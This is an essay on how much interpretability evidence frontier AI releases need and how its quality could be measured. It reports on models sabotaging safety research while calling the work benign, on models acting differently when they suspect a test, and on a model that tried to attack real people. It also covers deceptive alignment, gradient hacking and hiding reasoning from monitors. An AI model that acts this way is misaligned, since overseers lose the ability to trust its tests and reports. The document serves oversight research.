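# How well an advanced AI model must be understood before release, and whether the measures can be standardised

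## What interpretability evidence is and why a release decision might need it

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model and how that produces its behaviour. It is relevant to the release of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because developers choose how a model learns but have much less control over what it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow.

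Developers judge whether a model is fit for release mainly by behavioural evaluations, which test only what the model outputs for given inputs. Interpretability evidence consists of findings about the model's internal workings that support or undermine claims about how the model will behave. Whether to require such evidence before release, and how much, depends on what the available tools can deliver and what behavioural evaluations miss.

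### What there is to read inside a model

A language model is a long calculation. It breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them using the model's weights. The weights are numbers set during training, and afterwards they stay the same for every user and question. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. The intermediate results are called activations, and they change with every input.

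Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model and record every activation, but these numbers aren't labelled with what they represent. Researchers first looked for meaning one neuron (one position in the list) at a time. Barez and colleagues describe studies from 2015 and 2016 that found single neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now look for features, which are patterns in the activations that they take to represent one concept each.

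A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features. If x is the list of activations at one point in the model, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern belonging to one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. There are usually far more features than there are numbers in x, but training penalises the use of many at once, so only a few have strengths above zero for any given token. To label a feature, a researcher collects the texts on which it is strong and looks for what they share. If they all concern doses of medicine, for example, the researcher labels the feature that way as a hypothesis. The sum only approximates x, and whatever it fails to reproduce goes unexplained. By mid-2024, according to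 Barez and colleagues, researchers could extract such features from models with billions of weights.

Features are the basic units of an explanation, and a circuit is a fuller account of how a model produces a particular behaviour. It consists of a subset of the model's parts, with their connections, that is said to carry out the behaviour. For example, given the words "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". A circuit for this behaviour might include parts that detect both names, parts that detect that John has appeared twice, and parts that copy the remaining name to the output.

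Ablation is the standard way to check such an explanation. The researcher replaces the activations of one suspected part with neutral values, such as their average over many unrelated sentences, and runs the same sentence again. If the probability of "Mary" falls from 90% to 30% while the model handles other sentences as before, the behaviour depends on that part. If the probability hardly moves, the part may be irrelevant, or another part may have compensated for its loss, so a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one.

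A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. To build one for deception, a researcher records activations while the model produces statements already labelled honest or deceptive, then trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. Earlier probes were built to detect grammatical categories or sentence length. Barez and colleagues rightly urge caution about what a successful probe shows, because information can be present in the activations without influencing what the model does.

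The newest of these tools is the activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe what another model's activations contain. People can read its descriptions without expertise, but this is also a risk, because a fluent description can include information that the activations don't contain.

### Explaining a decision and understanding a model

People use "explanation" for two different things in this area. One is the reasons for a single past decision, given in a form that the person affected can contest. A brief on interpretability by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the examples of a job candidate who sues for discrimination and a bank customer who asks why their credit limit is low. A good answer to the customer might be that their short credit history lowered the limit and that two more years of payments would have raised it.

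People deciding whether to release a model want to know what it may do across millions of future inputs, many of which nobody has thought to try. A faithful account of one credit decision would help them little, because the model may work quite differently on the next input. A good general understanding of the model, in turn, may not help the bank's customer, who needs the reasons for one decision and could do nothing with a catalogue of features. A developer can therefore satisfy a duty to explain individual decisions and still be unable to predict how its model will act with new tools and instructions. The rest of the discussion concerns prediction.

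### What output tests leave open

Behavioural evaluations measure what people care about, but their first weakness is that they can miss rare failures. If a model passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. For a model that handles a million such requests a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 failures daily. The bound holds only if the requests in use resemble those in the test.

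Different internal processes can produce the same outputs, and running more trials does not remove this difficulty. One model may refuse to help with cyberattacks because it has learned to refuse such requests in general, while another may refuse because the test prompts share some surface trait that real requests lack, and the two would score the same. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model acts as its developers want during training and testing while pursuing some other aim.

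Evaluators can partly address this problem by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they act. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the British government, used this text when it tested whether Anthropic's models would sabotage safety research. In some tests, the model's record of earlier work already contained reasoning about sabotage. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, in 65% of cases its reasoning discussed sabotage while it presented the work as benign. The rate for two other Claude models was 5–8%. An evaluator who saw only the finished work would have missed these cases.

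That remedy is becoming less effective. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from UK AISI's pre-release testing that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any working, up from a previous best of about six minutes. A model that can do this much without writing it out has less need to write down a plan. Recent models are also better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

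Developers expect chain-of-thought monitoring to keep getting harder. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports experiments at OpenAI in which better base models and some architecture changes improved reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning could increase a model's control over what it writes. Pachocki acknowledges that both measures are imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would perform, but the results on both support that expectation.

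### Evaluation awareness

The objection to output tests that has gained the most support recently is that a model may recognise that it is, or may be, under test, which is called evaluation awareness. Researchers call this awareness verbalised when it appears in the model's written reasoning, and unverbalised when only the activations show it. If a model behaves differently when it has this awareness, a test measures how it acts when it thinks it is being watched. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, describes the feared outcome in cybersecurity, where a model that seemed cooperative in testing could accumulate credentials and resist shutdown once deployed with broad network access.

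Direct evidence shows that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that the company, which tests models for deception, ran with OpenAI on the model o3. The experimenters edited the model's reasoning and counted how often it then took covert actions. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the experimenters changed the reasoning themselves, the results are evidence of cause and effect. The ordinary test detected covert actions but understated their frequency by nearly half.

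Reading the reasoning text catches only some of this awareness. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, in which probes and an activation verbaliser found a 6.5% rate of unverbalised awareness, compared with 0.8% for verbalised awareness.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports a much higher figure. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The finding concerns a model in wide use, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos as the same underlying model as the generally available Fable, offered without some of Fable's safeguards to approved organisations working in cybersecurity and biomedicine.

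The 96% is the share of episodes, or separate runs of the test, in which the model considered the possibility. A run could count whether the model became convinced or raised the idea and then dropped it. The figure also comes from a single test, and other tests may be more or less recognisable.

The 96% figure also doesn't measure how well the model can tell a test from real use. To measure that, one would also need to know how often the model suspects a test during real work. If it did so in 96% of real tasks too, its suspicions would not distinguish the two at all. Models do sometimes mistake something real for a test, and this can be dangerous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which Mythos 5, an earlier model, tried during a UK AISI test to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replications,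 the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. However, UK AISI's sabotage research found that every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from deployment data when prompted to do so, though they may not do this unprompted.

Most importantly, the 96% figure does not show whether awareness affected the model's conduct. The model may have behaved in those episodes exactly as it would have otherwise. Anthropic's own measure comes closer to showing this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model.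 Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, and Opus 5.5 in 36%. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, since correcting the test results for awareness requires both the direction and the size of the effect.

The figures 0.8%, 6.5%, 43% and 96% can't be compared directly, because they come from different tests and models, each with its own rule for what counts. They support the modest conclusion that, for current frontier models, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use than it would be if the model could not suspect the test. Apollo Research goes further and holds that evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every test conducted on outputs alone. That is a prudent working rule but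 stronger than the evidence supports, and the company's work would benefit from the deeper access it recommends. Developers concede part of the point. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on its alignment assessment to argue that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, but lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than Anthropic believes.

Barez and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether current interpretability methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly. A probe can be wrong, so a requirement that accepted any internal measurement as reassurance could leave everyone worse informed than before.

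### What a requirement has to settle

Anyone writing a requirement must therefore first specify what the developer has to understand. Present methods cannot explain a whole model. A workable target is a specific question, such as whether the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, or whether it has a hidden goal.

The next choice is how well the model must be understood. Detecting that a model suspects it is being tested is different from explaining what triggers the suspicion, or predicting what the model would do without that suspicion. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has argued for judging developers on how well they understand their models as well as on how the models behave, which would require a standard for how much understanding is enough.

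As interpretability evidence, a developer might offer labelled features, an ablation, a probe with known error rates, or a record of finding flaws that someone else had planted in a model. These differ greatly in strength, and a developer who is free to choose among them will probably offer whichever takes the least work.

Finally, the requirement has to specify who must be convinced: the developer's staff, an outside evaluator, a regulator, or the public. This choice limits what can serve as proof. For example, checking a probe requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and activations as well as its inputs and outputs. An evaluator without that access has to trust the developer's reported result.

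## Choosing how much understanding to require

A requirement to understand a model could be as weak as publishing a note on whatever the developer tried, or as strong as giving a complete account of how the model works. Developers can easily meet the weakest requirement with current methods, but are nowhere near meeting the strongest. The right level depends on which failures the requirement should catch and how much anyone can prove about a model that may be deceptive.

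### Six requirements, from weakest to strongest

Disclosure is the least a regulator could require. The developer would publish whatever interpretability work it did, and a developer that did none could comply by saying so. Disclosure lets outsiders compare developers and notice when one stops doing the work. It does not reveal flaws the developer did not look for, and it sets no standard for the work.

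A more demanding rule would require evidence from inside the model that adds to what output tests show. The developer would have to present a finding that could have changed the verdict on the model. For example, it could report how often the model suspects a test without saying so in its output, or how the model behaves when researchers suppress that suspicion and repeat a sabotage test. This would catch some models that pass only because they recognise the test, but it would miss failures that the tests never provoke. It would also leave open what happens if the finding is bad, because a developer could comply just by producing the evidence.

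To rule out one named failure, the developer and the regulator would agree in advance on the failure and a tolerable rate, for example that the model sabotages no more than one coding task in a thousand. The evidence would combine output tests, a probe with known error rates, and ablations showing that the model uses what the probe detects. Such a rule catches only the named failure, and only in the conditions the tests cover. Its weak point is the probe's error rate. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that measuring this rate requires examples people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that researchers currently lack them. A false statement may be a mistake or part of a role the model was given, rather than deception. Failures with a visible sign, such as a deleted log file, are easier to label than failures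 defined by intent.

A regulator could go further and require the developer to explain what caused each serious failure in testing or use. The developer could then no longer pick the questions that its tools answer well. The rule would help to catch repeat failures with a known cause, but not new kinds of failure. In *Interpretability requirements*, written for engineers of safety-critical systems, Ward notes that some projects need to explain accidents afterwards, while in others no accident is permissible and engineers need to predict what the model will do. A rule about past failures therefore suits only projects in which an accident can be tolerated.

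Worst-case assurance means showing that no dangerous mechanism exists anywhere in the model, even if the model is trying to conceal one. It would catch deceptive alignment, the failure that output tests handle worst. It would still miss harm that doesn't come from the model's own aims, such as a criminal misusing an obedient model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) treats making credible claims that dangerous mechanisms are absent as a central challenge for regulation, and calls the problem largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public.

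The strictest possible requirement is complete reverse engineering, which means translating the whole network into an account that people can follow and that reproduces what the model does. In principle this would expose every mechanism, though people might still fail to foresee how the mechanisms would interact in a new setting. Some of the researchers best placed to attempt complete reverse engineering have turned to other work. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the company's team moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse engineering to problems on which it can measure progress.

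### Hubinger's case for judging the developer

*Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (Evan Hubinger, 2023) sets out the main argument for requiring understanding. The argument starts from the distinction between capability and alignment evaluations, which Hubinger developed in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something if it tried, while an alignment evaluation tests whether, and in what circumstances, it would try.

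A model that recognises a test can tailor its answers to it. When testing capabilities, evaluators can counter this by training the model further on the task first. To test whether a model could help to develop biological weapons, for example, they split a set of questions at random, train the model on the correct answers to one part and test it on the other. If the model gives wrong answers on purpose, the training penalises them and adjusts the weights towards correct ones. To resist, the model would have to control how training changes it, which researchers call gradient hacking. Hubinger expects models to be unable to do this until they are well beyond human ability, unless developers give them access to their own weights or a place to record commitments.

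The countermeasure is less reliable when humans can't write the correct answers and the model has to learn from rewards for its own attempts, because training can't reward an action the model never attempts.

For alignment, the countermeasure doesn't work at all. If evaluators train a model to accept being shut down and it then does, they learn only that it can behave that way, not what it would have done without the training. They are left with ordinary output tests, which are trustworthy only if the model isn't gaming them, and those tests can't establish that.

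The model also has an advantage in telling tests from reality, because it can wait for a sign that evaluators cannot fake. Hubinger cites an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model looks for the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody is known to have factored it. The model can check proposed factors by multiplying them, but evaluators can't supply the factors, so they can never observe what the model does when it sees them.

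Hubinger argues that checking a finished model for deception means contending with a capable adversary that wants to avoid detection, whereas preventing deception during training may not. But developers would have little reason to work on prevention if passing an outside body's output tests became synonymous with safety. He would therefore evaluate whether the developer understands what sort of model it has and why training produced it. He would also keep output tests to measure capability and to catch the failures they can detect.

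Later evidence on evaluation awareness supports the premise, but the conclusion is less secure because judging understanding is an improvement only if someone can measure it, and Hubinger had no method for that. He named the assumption that would make each kind of output test trustworthy, but wrote only three question marks for tests of understanding.

He did say that a standard should favour no particular method, partly because methods change and partly because developers would accept a neutral standard more readily. He said explicitly that he was not asking for a standard based on reverse engineering. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) suggests what neutral criteria might look like: whether a claim about a model's internals could be proved wrong, whether others can reproduce it, and whether it predicts anything. The paper rates four common families of methods and finds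 that none meets all three criteria. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility. Probes pass on reproducibility but get a "maybe" on the other two.

Hubinger also wanted the required understanding to be enough to catch dangerous failures, though he admitted that nobody might yet have understood a model that well. He wanted the requirement to tighten as capability tests show models becoming more powerful. This is sensible, but one large jump in capability could raise the requirement beyond what any interpretability team can meet. In a later comment, he added that the standard should give worst-case guarantees. Evidence that a developer understands a model well only on average, over a narrow set of inputs, would have the same weakness as output tests.

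Regulators also need a way to examine the people involved. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose one for whoever approves a deployment. That person would have to show that they can reason about the case for safety, explain it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They would have to show the same understanding of the system in its setting and of the decision itself, and list what they do not understand and whether it matters. The researchers devised tests for the decision-maker at a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots, but nobody has taken the tests yet. The method would expose an executive who signs a document they can't defend. It can't make up for missing knowledge of the model, although an honest list of gaps would at least show what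 is missing.

### Prediction as a test of understanding

A regulator might ask developers to forecast how a model will behave in new situations, since people who understand a model ought to be able to predict it. Hubinger sees the appeal, because whether a model will turn on its developers is also a question about behaviour in a new situation. But evaluators can only score forecasts about situations they can create, and he sees no reason why success there should carry over to the cases that matter. He also points out that a developer could forecast well without understanding the model, by training a similar one and watching what it does.

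Recent evidence supports his last point. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 traits, such as cooperation, power-seeking and spitefulness. The researchers strengthened one trait at a time in a model, for instance by training it on 50 demonstrations, and measured how the other traits shifted. Some shifts were unexpected and unwelcome. For example, training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

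They then compared ways of forecasting the shifts, using a rank correlation where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. Running the same training on other models scored 0.71. Instructing the model to display the trait and observing what else changed scored 0.58. Claude Opus 5.5, working from a description of the experiment, scored about 0.35. The best forecast required no knowledge of how any model works. They tested only three models, the largest with 120 billion weights, and ran each combination once, so the exact ranking could change.

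A forecast can also draw on a model's internals. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that the extent to which a model uses the same circuit for two formats predicts whether it will solve a sum in one format if it can solve it in the other. This is closer to what Hubinger wants, because the forecast rests on a claim about mechanism. But researchers can test this forecast by checking every sum, and they have no such check on what a model would do once it believed nobody was watching.

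Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, proposed making prediction a legal condition. In *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023), the government supplies hundreds of varied prompts, such as "In the year 2042, humans finally", and the developer must predict the probabilities the model assigns to the next token. The developer may not run the model, and may use other AI systems only if it can predict those too, which largely prevents it from passing by training a similar model. The developer passes if its average error, measured in logarithms of probability, stays under a fixed tolerance. For example, if it predicts 40% for a token and the model gives 30%, the error is ln(0.40/0.30), about 0.29.

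Turner expected the rule to stop new frontier models for a long time, and he thought this would be good. He conceded that the rule might be too strict, since meeting it would probably take serious effort even for a two-layer model with 6.3 million weights.

Hubinger replied in the comments to Turner's post with a thought experiment. A deceptive model of superhuman ability predicts web text during training only because doing so serves its hidden goal. A developer could forecast its outputs by treating it as a nearly perfect predictor of web text. These forecasts would require no knowledge of the goal and would be accurate until the model found a good opportunity to act on it.

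Turner answered that a model's exact probabilities reveal something about its internals, though he was unsure how much. He also suggested asking developers to predict outputs after an ablation or another edit to the activations. This improves on the original test because knowledge of web text is little help in predicting a damaged model, but it still covers only situations that evaluators can produce. Another commenter pointed out that a developer could train a model to be simple and predictable unless a secret string precedes the prompt, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests. A model that predictably does harm would also pass the test.

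Turner soon stopped describing the test as sufficient for deployment. In March 2024 he withdrew his endorsement because he no longer believed in deceptive alignment. He had changed his mind about the threat, so his withdrawal is not evidence about how well the test would work.

### Explaining failures and removing training data

In comments on his own post, Hubinger offered two further tests. One would require developers to explain exactly why each failure happened. He thought this might be enough if AI advances slowly, since a developer who could explain every failure so far would have met a demanding standard and might be able to prevent a catastrophic one. But he cautioned that at some point a failure may be impossible to recover from.

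After a failure, it is also easy to find an explanation that fits the facts, whether or not it is right, and even a good inquiry may not find the cause. A full explanation of Mythos 5's attempted attack on real people, for example, would identify what in its training made the model so ready to believe that its targets were simulated. A regulator could require the developer to show that changing the supposed cause makes the failure appear and disappear in new cases. Someone other than the developer should keep the list of failures, because a company that must explain every recorded incident has a reason to record fewer.

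Hubinger's other test is whether a developer can remove a behaviour by removing training data alone. Almost any developer can suppress a specific failure by adding examples of good behaviour, but removing the right data would show that the developer knows what the model learned from which examples. Hubinger accepted a commenter's point that retraining a frontier model for this purpose would cost too much, and he was unsure whether passing the test would be necessary or sufficient for safety.

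Researchers have since run the experiment on smaller models. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad material makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations. After they trained a 7-billion-weight model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They then estimated how much each example had contributed, removed a fifth of the data and trained again. Removing the most influential fifth cut the rate to about 40%, removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random fifth barely changed it.

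The estimates are clearly informative, but a model that misbehaves 40% of the time has not been repaired. Repair was difficult in this set-up because every example was bad advice, and a random 5% of them was enough to produce roughly the full effect. *Concept Influence* (2026), which uses interpretability to trace a trait to training examples, reports better results with data that mixed good and bad examples. In every setting it tested, removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the misaligned trait.

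However, passing a data-removal test on mixed data is weak evidence of understanding. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, filtering only for text that looked harmful changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering by their estimates of influence. A developer could therefore pass by deleting whatever looks harmful. The test gives stronger evidence when the data responsible for a failure look innocent, so a regulator who adopts it should choose failures of that kind.

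### Best-case and worst-case transparency

All these tests are limited because understanding something about a model is different from being able to rule something out. Hubinger (2022), in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, calls the first best-case transparency and the second worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency requires researchers to choose a part of the model and work out what it does, while worst-case transparency requires them to establish that no part or combination of parts does a particular thing. Even if they understand a thousand parts well, this supports the worst-case claim only if they know that nothing relevant lies outside those parts.

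His tree arranges the problems researchers would have to solve into eight levels. The levels differ in whether the claim covers chosen parts of the model or all of it, and in whether the tools still work on a model that is trying to defeat them. They also differ in what researchers can do about training. At some levels they can only inspect a trained model, at others they can explain how training produced it, and at the hardest they can train on a tool's readings without making the tool unreliable. That last ability matters because training tends to exploit flaws in measurements. If a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and developers train the model until that reading disappears, the model may have stopped caring about coins or may now represent them in a way the tool misses.

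| Level | What researchers could do | What they still could not do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain most of a model's main parts | Rule out anything in the remaining parts, or in how parts interact |
| 2 | Explain why those parts developed during training | Make claims about the whole model |
| 3 | Train on a tool's reading of one part and still trust the reading | Enforce a property throughout the model |
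| 4 | Establish whether a property exists anywhere in a model that is not deceptive | Trust the result if the model might be deceptive |
| 5 | Explain how such a property arose in training | Reliably remove it |
| 6 | Train such a property in or out of a model that is not deceptive | Detect deception directly |
| 7 | Detect deception in a model that is trying to evade the tools | Train the deception away |
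| 8 | Train deception away and know that it has gone | Decide what sort of model they ought to want |

The levels build on one another, although Hubinger expected researchers to achieve parts of several levels at once. Results at levels 4 and 5 hold only for models that are not deceptive, and researchers at those levels can't tell which models are deceptive.

He begins to think a solution is within reach at Level 6, because it allows an indirect approach to deception. Developers would find something a model needs in order to deceive, such as the ability to plan far ahead, and keep the model from acquiring it during training. The approach fails if a model can become deceptive without it.

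Level 1 is enough if the requirement is only for evidence to supplement output tests. Worst-case assurance needs level 7, or level 6 plus a convincing argument about what deception depends on. Ruling out a named failure falls between these two. Level 1 tools and good experiments may be enough if the claim covers only tested conditions, but a claim about the whole model needs at least level 4.

A commenter on the post objected that "best-case" and "worst-case" are confusing names, and preferred "partial" and "comprehensive". These words are better for drafting a rule because they describe how much of the model a claim covers, but the rule would have to state separately whether the model might be working against the investigators. The commenter also doubted that partial understanding would grow into comprehensive understanding, which they expected to need a fundamentally different approach.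 If that is right, explaining more of a model's features would not show that a developer is approaching worst-case assurance.

### Nanda's case for one layer among several

Some people still have high hopes for the upper levels. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that if developers could look inside models, they might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the founders of the field, replied in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He used to believe that a deceptive AI can easily fake its words but not its thoughts, so highly reliable safeguards must come from reading its thoughts. He now thinks this argument holds output tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either.

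Nanda's reasons are partly technical. Tools such as sparse autoencoders leave errors and miss things, and no one has a correct answer to check an explanation against. Models also appear to contain a long tail of messy rules and special cases alongside some tidy structure, and a capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them. Above all, Nanda doesn't see how anyone could prove that a model has no deceptive mechanism. Investigators who find none may have missed one, and he asks whether they would need to understand 90% of the model, 99%, or 99.99%.

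One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Nanda replied that the reconstructed part might carry over things nobody had noticed, and that harmless-looking rules could combine into something unexpected. Another commenter observed that existing explanations account for no more than 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they address. Nanda also said he would be shocked if probes could detect things with more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar conditions on new generations of models.

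He still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several. A probe that needs little compute can screen everything a model does and pass suspicious cases to a check that needs more. Researchers can manipulate a model's belief that it is under test, or use internal evidence to investigate strange behaviour. An imperfect tool adds value if its mistakes differ from those of the other safeguards. Suppose output tests miss 10 in every 100 dangerous models and a probe misses 30. If the misses are independent, both will miss about 3 of the same models. If the probe learned from examples that people labelled by reading outputs, it may miss the same models as the tests, and both could miss up to 10.

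Hubinger and Nanda would both combine output tests with internal evidence, and neither thinks that present tools can guarantee safety. They differ over whether internal evidence could eventually support a guarantee. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger judges most current models to be fairly well aligned but expects that models will become harder to oversee through their behaviour as they improve. He sees no fundamental reason why overseeing their internals must also get harder, because a more capable model is better at pretending to be aligned in a test but not clearly better at doing so without thinking about it.

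Hubinger's own earlier work is the best reply to this. In 2022 he argued that a deceptive model could escape inspection without knowing how the tools work. For example, it could resolve to behave well until something very strange happens and otherwise not think about deception. He compared this to people learning to beat a lie detector. Settling the matter would take evidence from a highly capable model that is really trying to hide, and no such evidence exists.

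Nanda's view is therefore the safer basis for a requirement today, but it has a gap. A commenter on his post raised the case of a safe model and a dangerous one that give the same results in every output test. Only internal evidence could help there, however flawed it is. To accept both points, a regulator can require every frontier model to have internal evidence that adds to output tests, and require developers to rule out a named failure where a capability test shows that the failure could do serious harm. Explanations of past failures would then show whether the developer is learning from its mistakes.

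### One model under three requirements

Suppose a developer wants to release a coding agent. In 3,000 trials that give it a chance to sabotage its task, it never does so, which means its true sabotage rate is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A probe indicates that the agent suspected it was being tested in 40% of the trials. The developer runs another 3,000 trials while suppressing the features linked to that suspicion, and the agent commits sabotage in 9 of them, a rate of 0.3% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.14% to 0.57%). As a control, the developer suppresses unrelated features to the same degree and sees no sabotage.

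If the rule requires only internal evidence that adds to output tests, the developer has complied, because its evidence considerably changed the assessment of the agent. The rule does not prevent the developer from releasing the agent anyway.

If the rule sets a limit of one sabotaged task in a thousand when the agent doesn't suspect a test, the agent fails, because even the low end of the range is above the limit. It would have narrowly passed on the ordinary trials alone. Suppose the developer then retrains the agent, repeats the 3,000 trials with suspicion suppressed, and finds no sabotage. The agent now meets the limit, provided the suppression still works. If the developer used the probe's readings in the retraining, the agent may have learned to suspect tests in a way that the probe doesn't detect and the suppression doesn't block. The regulator should then ask for a new probe, built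 by people who took no part in the retraining.

Under a rule of worst-case assurance, the agent fails both before and after retraining. It might sabotage a task only in response to a cue that was absent from every trial, and more trials can't rule this out. The developer would have to show that no such mechanism exists anywhere in the network, which nobody can currently do for any frontier model. A regulator who adopted this rule today would halt all frontier releases, and should adopt it only if they intend to do that.

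## Measuring whether an explanation of a model is right

The verdict on the coding agent depended on whether the features that the developer suppressed represented the agent's suspicion of being tested. If they did not, the second set of trials did not measure what the developer said it measured. A regulator therefore has to check the explanation of the model as well as its behaviour.

Researchers check explanations in ways that are hard to compare. Barez and colleagues note that people judge sparse autoencoders by how closely they reproduce activations, but judge circuits by how much behaviour they preserve, even though both can be used to steer a model. Many papers also report selected examples, leave out failures, and skip comparisons with simple alternatives such as random directions in the activations. Barez and colleagues propose testing any method for attribution faithfulness, completeness,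 causal validity, stability and human interpretability, and a strong method should do well on all five.

### Attribution faithfulness

Most of the metrics start from the same measurement. An evaluator picks a behaviour B, represented by a set of prompts, and a score M for how strongly the model shows it. M(x) is the intact model's score on prompt x. The evaluator then replaces the activations of S, the parts that the explanation names, with reference values and runs the prompt again. The drop in the score is the intervention effect:

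s(S, x) = M(x) − M(x with S replaced)

In the sentence about Mary and John, if M is the probability of "Mary" and an ablation lowers it from 0.9 to 0.3, the effect is 0.6.

Measuring this for every part of a large model takes too long, so many methods estimate each part's importance instead. Attribution faithfulness is the match between the estimates, a(S, x), and the measured effects. Barez and colleagues call the main metric intervention-effect agreement:

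agreement = ρ(a(S, x), s(S, x)), across the prompts x in B

Here ρ is a correlation, which is 1 when the estimates rise and fall exactly with the effects and 0 when they are unrelated. A correlation ignores scale, so estimates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for true effects of 2, 4 and 6 would score 1. When a method is supposed to estimate the size of an effect, the evaluator should also report the average error, which is 3.6 in this example.

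Another check is to copy the activations of S from one prompt into another. If S controls flattery, copying its activations from a prompt that draws flattery into one that draws an honest answer should make the second answer more flattering. The evaluator reports how much of the original difference in flattery between the two answers the copying reproduces.

### Completeness

An explanation can be right about every part it names and still leave out most of what the model does. For a sparse autoencoder, the usual measure of completeness is loss recovery. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The evaluator substitutes the autoencoder's approximation for the real activations and compares the resulting loss with two others, the original model's loss and the loss after ablating the activations entirely:

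loss recovery = (L_reconstructed − L_ablated) / (L_original − L_ablated)

A value near 1 means that the approximation preserves most of what the model needs to predict text.

Loss recovery depends heavily on how the evaluator ablates the activations. Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.2. If replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss to 10, loss recovery is (2.2 − 10) / (2.0 − 10) = 0.975. If a milder ablation, such as replacing them with their average, raises it only to 4, loss recovery is (2.2 − 4) / (2.0 − 4) = 0.90. In both cases the autoencoder is the same and its reconstruction adds 0.2 to the loss, which, in the usual natural-log units, means that the model gives the correct next token about 18% less probability on average. A developer who may choose the ablation can improve the score by choosing a harsher one, so a rule should require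 the three losses as well as the ratio.

Averages can also hide prompts on which S has little or no effect. Barez and colleagues therefore suggest reporting behavioural coverage, the share of prompts on which S has at least some minimum effect. A circuit with a very large effect on a tenth of the prompts and none on the rest could have a fairly high average effect, but its coverage would be only 10%.

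### Causal validity

Causal validity concerns whether the named parts produce the behaviour. It has three metrics, each averaged over the prompts in B:

necessity = 1 − (mean score with S replaced) / (mean score of the intact model)

sufficiency = (mean score with everything except S replaced) / (mean score of the intact model)

specificity = |s(S, B)| / Σ |s(S, B′)|

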